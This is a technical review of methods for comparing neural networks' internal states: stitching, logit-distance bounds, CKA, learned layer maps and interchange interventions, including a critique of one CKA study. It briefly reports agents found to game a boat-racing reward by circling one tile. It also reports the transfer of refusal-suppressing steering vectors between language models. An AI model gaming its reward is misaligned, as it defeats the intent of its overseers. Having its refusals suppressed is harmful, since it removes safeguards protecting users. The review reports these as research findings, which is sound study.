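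No affine map relates the two sets of states. In model 1, the states for cat and truck are opposites, so their average is (0, 0), and so is the average for dog and ship. An affine map from model 1 to model 2 would give both pairs the same average in model 2, but their averages there are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5).

If the first choice, "cat", is unavailable, model 1 is left choosing between "dog" and "ship", and model 2 between "truck" and "ship". Near-perfect agreement on easy decisions is therefore weak evidence about what two models would do without their preferred option.

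In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the readout vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear similarity of the states stayed at or below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found rearranged clusters in trained networks. In one classifier with two-number final states, trucks lay between cars and ships, but after retraining they lay between cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a linear similarity of only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because the two networks' probabilities weren't close (the KL divergence was about 1.1) and a two-number state leaves very little room to arrange the clusters. On a synthetic task, wider networks had more similar outputs and more similar states.

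A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, take the average squared difference between two models' logits, after shifting each model's logits to average zero. If $d^2$ is this difference and $m$ is the number of dimensions in the state, then

$$\text{linear similarity}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{d^2}{m\mu}$$

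where $\mu$ is the smallest of the $m$ main variances of the logits. In the example with four labels, $d$ is 4.2 when the readout vectors have length 3 and 14.1 when they have length 10, so it grows while the KL divergence shrinks. The guarantee is weak if some direction in the state barely affects the logits, because $\mu$ is then small.

A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance $d$ if no output is too improbable, but the limit is too loose to be useful. If every output has a probability of at least $\tau$, then $d^2$ is at most $4(\ln\tau)^2/\tau$ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

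The difference between the two measures also shows up in distillation, which trains a student model to copy a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues used pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with an attribute such as crest colour. They trained the teacher on both, so a linear probe could read the attribute from its final state. The students learned only from the teacher's outputs for the 33 classes:

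| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy (probe) | Linear similarity to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on squared logit distance | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The first student classified the birds at least as well as the teacher but lost nearly all the information about attributes, for which guessing scores 3%. However, it was further from the teacher in KL divergence than the second student was, so less successful training may explain part of this loss. Nielsen and colleagues used small models and leave language models to future work. They also caution that a teacher's logits for unlikely outputs may be mostly noise, which a student would copy.

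### One function, many internal states

A network's internal state is even less constrained before the final layer. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses linear networks with two layers of weights, where the internal state is $W_1x$ and the output is $W_2W_1x$. Two such networks can produce the same output with internal states that differ by a change of coordinates, which an affine stitch can undo. The state can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer ignores it or cancels it out. No linear map can recover this information from the state of a network that discarded it.

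This makes prediction scores misleading. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, the accuracy of predicting one network's states from another's depended mainly on how much unnecessary information each contained, and less on whether the two networks computed the same function. A state that preserves most of the input can predict the states of a network doing a different task. The opposite case, in which networks have identical states but compute different functions, is simpler to produce because it only requires changing $W_2$.

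Networks with nonlinear steps can also have different internal states but the same outputs. Braun and colleagues changed the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits until a chart of 1,024 neurons' activity on 1,024 pictures looked like two elephants, while its predicted labels for the training pictures stayed the same. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) constructed networks that give exactly the same output for every possible input but arrange those inputs in nearly uncorrelated ways. Adding, duplicating and rescaling neurons is enough to do this if the outgoing weights are adjusted to compensate. For example, a new neuron with outgoing weights of zero can dominate the distances between states without affecting the output.

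Separately trained networks often resemble each other, even though so many arrangements of their states are possible. Braun and colleagues suggest that robustness to small errors in the weights may be part of the reason. If a network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, where $w_1w_2=1$, small random errors in the weights produce an output error with a variance proportional to $w_1^2+w_2^2$. This sum is 2 if both weights are 1, but about 100 if they are 10 and 0.1. In the linear networks, minimising the effect of such errors fixes the arrangement of the states up to rotation and reflection. Neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data does this. Training that favours small weights could therefore make separately trained networks similar.

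The alternatives can be close to an ordinary trained network. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) search for them by changing a network's weights while keeping its outputs nearly constant. They use the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, to find directions in which small weight changes hardly affect the outputs. They take a small step in one of these directions, correct the weights to restore the original outputs, and repeat, recalculating the Hessian when necessary. They can also choose steps towards a goal, such as making the internal states as different as possible.

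They applied this to a vision transformer with 22 million weights that classifies ImageNet pictures. They changed its weights to lower the highest CKA between any layer of the new network and any layer of the original, while holding its outputs nearly constant on 512 photographs of places. The weights changed by only 1.3%. The network kept its top predictions on the 512 photographs, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Yet by CKA it was less similar to the original than any of seven other trained models, or even an untrained network.

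This result is consistent with the theorem about final states. Rotating the states doesn't change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does, so two sets of states can be exact linear functions of each other and still have a low CKA. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and this network's final state has 384 numbers, so to the extent that the outputs match, the final states should still be linearly related, at least in the directions that affect the readout. A stitch between the original and altered networks would show how much of the difference an affine map can remove.

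A smaller experiment gives better evidence of a change in the computation. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues used recurrent networks trained to store three binary values. The original networks represented each of the eight combinations as a state that stayed fixed until new input arrived. After the search, one network's state kept drifting within eight separate regions, but mostly in directions that didn't affect the readout, so its outputs remained stable. Other altered networks matched the original on the normal task but recovered less well from disturbances or gradually lost the stored values during long waits. Matching results on ordinary tests therefore don't guarantee the same behavior under unusual conditions.

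In another experiment, they preserved an agent's reward instead of its outputs. The agent steered a boat round a track and earned points for entering certain tiles in the right direction. They started the search from ten agents that went round the track as intended. Three ended up moving on and off a single tile, which earned the points without making any progress. Equal rewards are therefore much weaker evidence than equal outputs that two agents make the same choices.

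### The same state, different choices

The theorem runs from outputs to states, and the reverse doesn't hold. Two models with swapped readouts are an extreme case, but a much smaller difference can change a choice. Suppose models A and B are both in the state (1, 1) and choose between two actions. Their readouts differ in a single number:

| | Readout for action 1 | Readout for action 2 | Score for action 1 | Score for action 2 |
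|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1.2, 0.8) | (0.9, 1.0) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Model B | (1.0, 0.8) | (0.9, 1.0) | 1.8 | 1.9 |

If each model takes the action with the higher score, A takes action 1 and B takes action 2. For a state $(h_1,h_2)$ with positive entries, A takes action 1 when $h_1$ is more than two-thirds of $h_2$, while B takes it only when $h_1$ is more than twice $h_2$. The models therefore take different actions when $h_1$ lies between these limits and the same action when it lies outside them, as in (3, 1) and (1, 3).

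The probabilities in the close case are also almost the same. A gives action 1 a probability of 52.5% and B gives it 47.5%, so the KL divergence is only 0.005. The models always disagree if each takes its highest-scoring action. If they draw their actions at random from these probabilities, they match 49.9% of the time, almost as often as two copies of A, which match 50.1% of the time.

Comparing the readouts separately isn't enough either. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) give an example in which one linear map relates the two models' states perfectly, another relates their readout vectors perfectly, and the output probabilities still differ. If $A$ maps the first model's states to the second's, the probabilities match only if the inverse transpose of $A$ does the same for the differences between readout vectors. A rotation is its own inverse transpose, which is why Lee and colleagues could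 use a single map for both when it was close to a rotation. In the example above, the map between states is the identity, so the difference between readout vectors would have to be the same in both models, but it is (0.3, −0.2) in model A and (0.1, −0.2) in model B.

### What a borrowed back part can show

When a stitch feeds the state from A's front part into B's back part, success shows that B's back part can use A's state. It doesn't show that A's own back part would take the same action. In the example, A and B have the same states, so a stitch that changes nothing is perfect. The joined model takes action 2, as B does, although A would have taken action 1.

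To find out where a difference in choices comes from, one can run A, B and the joined model on the same inputs and compare their choices where A and B disagree. If the joined model matches A, A's state was enough to make B's back part choose as A does, which points to a difference before the cut. If it matches B, the back parts probably treat the same information differently. Joining B's front part to A's back part and repeating the test provides a check.

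The table shows both patterns with perfect stitches. In the first row, A and B have the readouts above and both are in state (1, 1). In the second row, both have A's readout, but B's state is (1, 2), which gives scores of 2.8 and 2.9.

| What differs | A chooses | B chooses | A's front, B's back | B's front, A's back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The readout | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 2 | Action 1 |
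| The state | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 1 | Action 2 |

If both joined models make the same choice, the front and back parts contribute jointly, or one of the stitches has distorted the state. Repeating the comparison at several cuts can narrow down the source of the difference. When A's front is joined to B's back, moving the cut deeper shifts the computation from nearly all B's to nearly all A's. If the joined model switches from B's choice to A's along the way, the difference arises in the layers around the switch.

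Overall accuracy would hide these patterns. Athanasiadis and colleagues use a more suitable measure for image classifiers, scoring how closely the joined model's class probabilities agree with B's on each picture. They include A's own agreement with B for comparison. Recording the difference between the two actions' scores would also show whether the joined model moved towards A even if its choice didn't change.

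The comparison also needs controls for the effect of the stitch itself. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026), a particle physics paper, provides a template by joining two classifiers in both directions, and each one to itself, at five depths and with five random seeds. If joining B to itself changes its choice on 8% of inputs, a similar rate in the A–B combination is not evidence that the models differ.

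Such controls matter because a small mismatch at the cut can grow in later layers. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), stitches between two large vision models matched the states at the cut very closely, but the final states were much further apart, especially after early cuts. The joined models could be more accurate than either original, and joining each model to itself with the same trainable stitch produced only part of that improvement. So when a joined model makes a choice that neither A nor B would make, that isn't necessarily a sign of damage.

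The way the stitch is trained can also bias the result. If the training rewards A's choices, a late stitch may learn to reproduce them whatever B's readout is like. Direct matching has the opposite bias, because it pulls A's states towards B's and may remove the difference that led A to choose differently. Fitting the stitch on general text and testing it on separate decisions reduces both problems. Another check is a round trip like the one Chen and colleagues used, which translates A's state into B's coordinates and back. If A's own back part still makes the original choice from the translated state, the relevant information has survived. If the joined model then makes B's choice, a difference between the back parts is a more likely explanation than the stitch.

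## Similarity measured layer by layer

Stitching two models at every layer is slow, so most studies that compare models from the first layer to the last use a similarity score, which needs only the models' internal states for the same inputs. The most common score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). One CKA study of 16 language models concludes that they process a problem in similar ways but diverge when they begin to produce the answer. If so, the models would be interchangeable in their middle layers but not in the later layers where they choose an answer. However, the study's own results only partly support this conclusion, and other measurements of the late layers conflict with it.

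### How CKA works

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare networks. One runs $n$ inputs through both models and puts the states into two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's average, the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

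where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

CKA is also the cosine of the angle between two tables, one for each model, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. Each table contains the dot products between every pair of a model's centred states, which show which inputs the model represents similarly. The two models' states can have different numbers of dimensions, because each table has one row and one column per input.

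Here is a small example with four inputs:

| Input | State in A | State in B |
|---|---|---|
| One | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Two | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Three | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| Four | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |

The dot products of input one with the four inputs are 10, 8, −8 and −10 in A, and 10, 8, −10 and −8 in B. The cosine between these two lists is 0.99, and the full tables give the same value, so the CKA is 0.99. But if both models answer "yes" when the second number is positive, they disagree on inputs three and four. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which states vary most, and the output may depend on other directions.

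CKA can also be too low, because it changes when the states are stretched in one direction, though not when they are rotated or uniformly rescaled. If A's states are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and B's are the same with the first number multiplied by ten, CKA is only 0.71, although an affine stitch could undo the difference completely. CKA can therefore be low even at the last layer of two models with identical outputs.

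CKA also depends on the number of inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) showed in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that CKA can come close to its maximum when there are few inputs relative to the number of dimensions. For two matrices of independent random numbers, each with $n$ rows (inputs) and $p$ columns (dimensions), CKA is about $p/(n+p)$. With 3,000 dimensions, this is 0.94 for 200 inputs and 0.79 for 800. Real states vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the effect on them is smaller, but it still makes scores from input sets of different sizes hard to compare.

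Architecture also affects the CKA score. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan et al., 2019) found that CKA groups recurrent networks by architecture even when they have learned the same task. Researchers still use CKA widely, partly because it could match up the layers of networks trained from different random starts when older measures such as SVCCA could not, a result that Csiszárik and colleagues recount.

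### A gap between early and late layers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and later added two with about 70 billion. The models answered 800 problems, 200 from each of four collections: GSM8K (school maths), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). For each problem, the researchers recorded each model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, in every layer. They computed CKA for all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

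They divided each model's layers into two stages by training linear probes to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They call the layers before a probe first beats chance "pre-decision" and the rest "post-decision". Average CKA was 0.875 in the pre-decision layers and 0.274 in the post-decision layers. The gap was larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. It averaged 0.60 with ordinary prompts and 0.52 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

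Similarity also varied with difficulty. Usama and Chang call a problem hard if at most four of the 14 models solved it and easy if at least ten did:

| Problems | CKA, hard | CKA, easy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 800 | 0.897 | 0.830 | +0.067 |
| All 800, with the 70B models included | 0.901 | 0.839 | +0.062 |
| ARC-Challenge | | | +0.110 |
| TruthfulQA | | | +0.084 |
| HellaSwag | | | +0.007 |
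| GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.89 | −0.122 |

Models were more alike on the problems they tended to fail, except in mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a hard prompt, which makes their states more alike. In six models, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48. They acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. A longer prompt also gives attention more tokens to spread over. They attribute the exception to arithmetic having few correct methods, which would push successful models towards the same one. They thought of this explanation after seeing the result, and say that it needs independent testing.

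Their overall conclusion is that language models share a way of perceiving their inputs but not a way of reasoning about them.

### Problems with the division

The division point probably doesn't mark where the model's answer is determined, because the probe predicts whether the answer will be right, not which answer the model will give. A model's activations could encode that a question concerns an obscure subject long before its answer is determined. With four collections pooled, a probe can even beat chance by detecting which collection a problem comes from, provided the model does better on some collections than on others.

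All the states come from the last token of the prompt, so the "post-decision" layers only prepare the first token of the reply, not the whole answer. A model that works through a maths problem in writing settles on the result many tokens later. Two models that reason the same way could also have different late states because they begin their replies with different words.

The layer-by-layer results are hard to reconcile with the gap. In a separate comparison, Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers and 0.917 for the deep ones. If 0.274 is an average over the layers after the division, at most 30% of those layers could score as high as 0.917, even if all the others scored zero. Usama and Chang don't explain the discrepancy. The last few layers may score very low, or the averaging may pair layers from quite different depths, since the division falls at a different layer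 in each model.

It also reports a CKA of 0.000 for the embedding layer, where each token has only its initial list of numbers, and attributes this to the models' different tokenizers. A simpler explanation is that the prompts end with the same token. Every prompt would then have the same initial state at that position, so subtracting the average would leave only zeros and CKA would be undefined. In that case, the reported zero is not evidence about how similar the models are at this layer.

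Pairs of untrained models, with random weights, had a higher CKA than trained pairs (0.864 against 0.612). Their nearest neighbours also overlapped more (0.592 against 0.435). An untrained Transformer still mixes information from the whole prompt into the last position, so prompts that share many words can have similar activations there in any such network. High similarity is therefore weak evidence that two models have learned the same thing. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less alike, but it could instead replace a trivial similarity with a smaller one that reflects what both models have learned. It is also unclear which layers these averages cover, because 0.612 is far below the scores for trained models' middle and deep layers.

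The results for individual answers look like the strongest evidence against using CKA to predict choices. For each pair of models, Usama and Chang computed CKA separately on different groups of problems, using layers from about a quarter to three-quarters of the way through:

| Problems on which the two models | CKA |
|---|---|
| Gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| Gave different answers | 0.951 |
| Were both right | 0.897 |
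| Were both wrong | 0.959 |
| Disagreed, with one right | 0.935 |

In 83 of the 91 pairs, the models' representations were more similar on problems where their answers disagreed than on problems where they agreed. This isn't independent of the difficulty result, because models disagree more often on hard problems. The two groups of problems also differ in size, which affects CKA. Still, the result shows that a high CKA score on a set of problems doesn't guarantee that the models answer them alike.

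Other measures give the difficulty result some support. Hard problems had a higher overlap of nearest neighbours than easy ones (0.645 against 0.584) and a higher SVCCA (0.847 against 0.793). Four base models showed the same pattern, with CKA falling from 0.962 on the hardest problems to 0.827 on the easiest. (The paper gives this difference as 0.117, but it is 0.135.) However, within the four collections the difference averages only +0.02, less than a third of the pooled figure. Part of the pooled difference may therefore arise because the hard and easy problems come from different mixes of collections.

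The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Usama and Chang's. CKA in the middle layers can be high for untrained models and for models that give different answers, so a high score doesn't establish that two models reason alike. The sharp divergence after a decision remains unproven. Even a real drop in CKA to 0.274 wouldn't show that the late layers are incompatible, because Kotama and colleagues successfully stitched together two models whose raw states had an average CKA of 0.05. Usama and Chang also overstate Bansal and colleagues' result by citing it as evidence that late stitches fail.

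### Removing the correctness signal

Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a probe to predict one model's correctness from its states, then applied the probe to another model's states to predict whether that model's answers were correct. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. The paper doesn't explain how the probe can be applied to a model whose states are a different length.

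They then removed the directions that the probe relied on from a model's states and counted how many answers changed. On the only five problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5% of answers changed, or about one of 70. A second test used problems that at least ten models had solved, with 60 to 100 problems per model. On average, 5.5% of answers changed, ranging from 3% to 7% across eight models.

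Usama and Chang call the shared information "epiphenomenal", meaning that it is present but has almost no effect. The experiment supports this for one kind of information, a linear signal of whether the answer will be right. A model doesn't need such a signal to answer a question. The problems were also easy, so a small disturbance was unlikely to change the answer. The experiment had no comparison with random directions, so it is unclear whether even the 5.5% is specific to correctness.

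Disabling single attention heads had a much larger effect. Across six models, disabling the most disruptive head in each changed between 20% and 63% of answers on 30 problems that the model had solved. This shows that the answers could change, but Usama and Chang caution that removing a whole head disrupts the model broadly and reveals little about correctness in particular. Other shared directions do affect outputs, since Kim and Han's translated vectors shifted Mistral's sentiment and refusals more than random vectors did.

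### Other measurements of the late layers

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) provides a useful check because it applies several similarity measures to the same states. It compares 16 models, from small encoders such as BERT to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The main measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), computes the distance between every pair of sentences in each model, ranks the pairs by distance and correlates the rankings from two models. Two other measures fit a map between the models. One allows only rotations and reflections, and the other allows any linear map.

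The same models can seem to diverge or converge depending on the measure. Similarity between models declined overall with depth when measured by RSA, but it rose through the middle layers on a general sample of sentences when measured by either of the fitted maps.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared nearest neighbours instead. In one example, a given text had similar sets of nearest neighbours in layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B (out of 32) and layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B (out of 42). This would be surprising if similarity generally collapsed in the late layers. Wolfram and Schein caution that the layers may be responding to superficial properties of the texts, but this doesn't explain why independently trained models would respond to the same properties.

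The measurements from earlier experiments don't agree on a trend either:

| Study | What it compares | Change towards the output |
|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang, in two stages | States, by CKA | Falls from 0.875 to 0.274 |
| Usama and Chang, by layer | States, by CKA | 0.944 in the middle, 0.917 in deep layers |
| Wu and Khosla, RSA | Distances between sentences | Falls |
| Wu and Khosla, fitted maps | States, after translation | Rises through the middle layers |
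| Lan and colleagues | Arrangement of matched features | Peaks in the middle |
| Ognev and colleagues | States predicted through shared features | 65% of variance in the middle, 60% late |
| Murphy and Brostow | Directions that promote given words | Rises from 0.50 to 0.78 |

Only the first row shows a collapse in similarity. A modest decline in how similarly models arrange their inputs is plausible in late layers, since the states there have to favour particular tokens and each model has its own vocabulary and habits of phrasing. Similarity can also decline between languages within a single model. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the arrangement of colours was most alike across languages in the early layers and generally less alike in later ones, though the size of the drop varied between models.

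All these scores average over many inputs, which can hide differences between models. Wu and Khosla found an RSA of about 0.53 between models on 10,000 web sentences. When they counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's 50 nearest neighbours in at least one model, the RSA fell to about 0.10. Models consistently place a sentence about cooking far from one about tax law, but they differ more in which of several cooking sentences they place closest together. These finer distinctions are more likely to matter in a close decision between similar options.

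They also tested which differences in meaning the score can detect. They compared one model's distances between the original sentences with the other model's distances between original and altered sentences. Adding or removing a negation, as in "Nobody is riding the bicycle" and "A person is riding the bicycle", reduced RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. But swapping the roles in "The president advised the doctor" hardly changed it. Two models could therefore have a high RSA even if only one of them represented who advised whom.

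### Similar states and different predictions

Late layers can make two of a model's internal states more alike while making the next-token predictions they produce more different. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* reports this in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared each model's states for the same word used in two senses, such as "mouse" in a sentence about a cat and in one about a computer. At every layer, they measured the cosine distance between the two states. They also applied the model's readout to each state, as if the network ended there, and measured how far apart the predictions were.

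In all three models, the states were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together. The predictions differed most in the final layers. A large component that both states share can produce this pattern. Suppose a readout uses the first number in a state as the score for "ran" and the second as the score for "clicked":

| | State in context one | State in context two | Cosine distance | Difference between the scores |
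|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 1 |
| Late layer | (3, 0, 10) | (0, 3, 10) | 0.08 | 3 |

The third number makes the late states almost parallel but doesn't affect the choice between the two words. CKA subtracts whatever is the same for all inputs, so this component wouldn't affect it, but a component that varied a lot between inputs would.

Scott and colleagues checked that the late states still controlled the output by moving the state for a word from one sentence to the other and letting the remaining layers run. The predictions followed the moved state, even in late layers where the two states had become more alike. The remaining differences are therefore small by cosine distance but still determine what the model predicts.

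Some of the example sentences are badly suited to this test. "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" are identical up to "bank", and these models process text only from left to right, so their states at "bank" must be the same for both meanings. In other pairs, part of the difference may come from the preceding words rather than the meaning. But the separation between distance and prediction doesn't depend on why the two states differ.

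In another experiment, Scott and colleagues set the state to zero one layer at a time. The intact models resolved ambiguous words equally well, but they differed in which layers they depended on. Layers at the same depth in two models may therefore perform different parts of the same task.

### Learned maps between layers

A study by Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, avoids fixing in advance which layers to compare. Their method, MATCHA, predicts all of a target model's layers from all of a source model's layers, using the states at the last token of a prompt. If $x_j$ is the source model's state at layer $j$, the prediction for the target's layer $\ell$ is

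$$\hat y_\ell = g\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}\,x_j\Big)$$

The weights $\alpha_{\ell j}$ are positive, add up to 1 for each target layer and depend on the input. For example, the mixture for target layer 12 might be 20% source layer 10, 50% layer 11 and 30% layer 12. The function $g$, a linear map followed by a small network, then converts the mixture into the target's coordinates. Because $g$ is the same for every layer, the weights have to account for most of the differences between layers.

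The researchers trained a map for each of the 42 ordered pairs among seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used about 1,000 varied prompts for training and another 300 for testing. The resulting weights mostly match early layers with early layers and late layers with late ones. But each target layer draws on several neighbouring source layers, and the pattern often departs from a straight line when the models have different numbers of layers. The correspondence was less clear for pairs that included Gemma.

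Sudakov and colleagues found that combining several source layers improved the prediction. Neighbouring layers of a Transformer hold similar states, so combining them could help simply by providing more information and averaging out noise, even if the source does not spread a computation over all of them.

The table compares MATCHA with two alternatives by retrieval score, which is how often the target model's real state for a prompt is the closest match to the state a map predicts. The first alternative uses the same kind of map as MATCHA but pairs layers at the same relative depth. The second, Command-V, also pairs layers by depth but fits a separate linear map for each pair.

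| Source and target | MATCHA | Fixed relative depth | Command-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of layers | 83.3% | 72.7% | 54.1% |
| Deeper to shallower | 84.7% | 75.7% | 61.7% |
| Shallower to deeper | 80.8% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

Identifying the right prompt out of 300 is much easier than reproducing everything the later layers need. Another measure comes closer to testing the output by passing the states through the target model's readout. The paper describes it both as the overlap between the five most likely next tokens and as the overlap between the five prompts with the most similar predictions. MATCHA scored between 0.42 and 0.46, which is about the score when three out of five items match. It beat fixed relative depth by only about 0.01 on this measure, compared with 9 to 12 percentage points on retrieval. Most of the improvement in predicting states therefore made little difference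 to the readout's output.

The maps can also make a probe trained on one model usable on another. Sudakov and colleagues trained probes on the target model to detect when it was about to answer a trivia question wrongly. They then mapped the source model's states into the target's coordinates and used the same probes to predict the source model's errors. They report the AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance.

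| Source and target | MATCHA | Fixed relative depth | Command-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of layers | 0.683 | 0.646 | 0.589 |
| Deeper to shallower | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.605 |
| Shallower to deeper | 0.693 | 0.664 | 0.601 |

The probe clearly transfers, but it is far from reliable. All the questions come from one collection, so it can't succeed by detecting which collection a question comes from, as Usama and Chang's probe might. It could still succeed by detecting obscure questions, which most models get wrong, and it would then work on two models even if they make their mistakes for different reasons.

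MATCHA also transferred refusal-suppressing vectors more effectively than the alternatives on all three sets of harmful requests. This comes closer to testing behaviour but, like other steering results, is weak evidence about the later layers.

The retrieval scores pool all the layers, so they don't show how well the last few match, but the probe results are more specific about depth. When Sudakov and colleagues chose the best probe for the translated states, it usually came from a layer about 40% to 75% of the way through the target model, though in Gemma it often came from an earlier one. The models' shared information about likely errors is therefore easiest to transfer well before the readout.

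## Interventions on the components that shape outputs

Two models can have matching features that are active on the same texts, but later layers may use those features differently or not at all. A score computed from the features' activations can't detect this difference. It appears only when someone changes the feature in each model and compares the effects on the output.

Switching off a component, as Usama and Chang did with attention heads, shows at most that the model depends on it. Replacing one value with another, and predicting the new output beforehand, is more informative.

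### An interchange, step by step

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applies this kind of replacement, called an interchange intervention, within a single network. A researcher proposes that part of the network's state holds some variable, copies that part from one run into another, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Because the variable may be spread over many units, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the state that gathers the variable into a few coordinates. In one test, the variable was whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", and every interchange had the predicted effect.

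Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends the method to pairs of networks. In the main task, a network reads some object tokens and then a trigger token. It must write one response token for each object and then stop. To test whether networks A and B use the same count, one does the following:

1. Run A on a sequence with three objects and record its state after the third.
2. Run B on a sequence with one object and pause it there.
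3. Rotate both states so that the count occupies the same coordinates in each.
4. Replace B's count with A's and leave the rest of B's state alone.
5. Rotate B's state back and let B continue.

If the trigger comes next, B should now write three responses instead of one. If another object comes first, it should write four. As a formula, the new state is

$$h_B^{\text{new}} = Q_B^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\big]$$

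where $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the two rotations (each with a uniform rescaling), and $D$ keeps the coordinates for the count and sets the others to zero.

For example, suppose A's state is (3, 7), where the first number is the count, and B's is (4, 1), where the second number is the count. A's state needs no rotation. Rotating B's by a quarter turn gives (1, −4), which puts the count first. Replacing the 1 with A's 3 gives (3, −4), and reversing the rotation gives (4, 3). B's count is now 3, and the 4, which may encode something unrelated, is unchanged, whereas a stitch would have replaced both numbers.

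The test is strong because its prediction is specific. A badly translated state might also change B's output, but it would rarely make B write exactly three responses and stop.

Grant trains the rotations on the predicted outputs, with both networks frozen. The training includes interchanges from A to B, from B to A, and between two runs of the same network. The score is the accuracy on new interchanges in the direction where accuracy is lowest.

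### What the interchanges found

Grant trained small recurrent networks (GRUs and LSTMs) and two-layer Transformers on counting tasks until they were more than 99.99% accurate. The interchanges worked well between GRUs trained from different random seeds, but mostly failed between the hidden states of GRUs and Transformers, although CKA and RSA suggested that those states were considerably similar.

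Earlier work on these Transformers explains the failure. A GRU keeps a running count in its state and updates it with each token. The Transformer recomputes the count from the earlier tokens at every step, so changing its state at one position doesn't change what it calculates at the next. Both networks give the right answer on almost every sequence, and neither their answers nor their similarity scores show that they use different procedures.

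Between two GRUs, a stitch restricted to two dimensions worked almost perfectly, while the interchanges needed about four. Grant points out that a stitch replaces the whole state, so it only has to supply one workable state for each output. It can also draw on information that A holds but never uses. For instance, if A's state recorded the sequence length, a stitch could turn that into a count for B. The interchanges within A discourage this, because swapping a number that A doesn't use wouldn't change A's output.

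Other experiments compared networks that use numbers for different purposes. Some GRUs had to write the count's remainder after division by four, or the count rounded to the nearest multiple of three. Interchanges within each network could isolate its count, but that count transferred less well to a GRU trained on the original task. Another GRU did chains of arithmetic, tracking both a running total and the number of operations left. The original network's count matched the number of operations left well and the running total less well, even when both covered the same range of values. So two networks can represent the same number in forms that aren't interchangeable, perhaps because one counts down and the other adds. However, Grant's maps can't stretch one direction more than another, so some of these differences might disappear under an affine map.

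Grant also fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, some on toxic text and others on non-toxic text. Interchanges worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one. Pairs of non-toxic models did about as well as the mixed pairs. All the copies started from the same weights, so these results provide little evidence about models from different developers.

The GRU results concern states separated from the output by only a small two-step readout. In the Transformers, Grant intervened after the first of two layers. The method can't guarantee that a swap excludes irrelevant activity, and the tasks are far simpler than those commercial models typically handle.

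### Late neurons that recur

Separately trained models might have the same late components if they share the machinery that produces their outputs. The best-known search for such components, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), compared the neurons of five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. A neuron here is one unit in a feed-forward layer that reads the residual stream through one set of weights and, when active, adds a fixed vector back to the stream.

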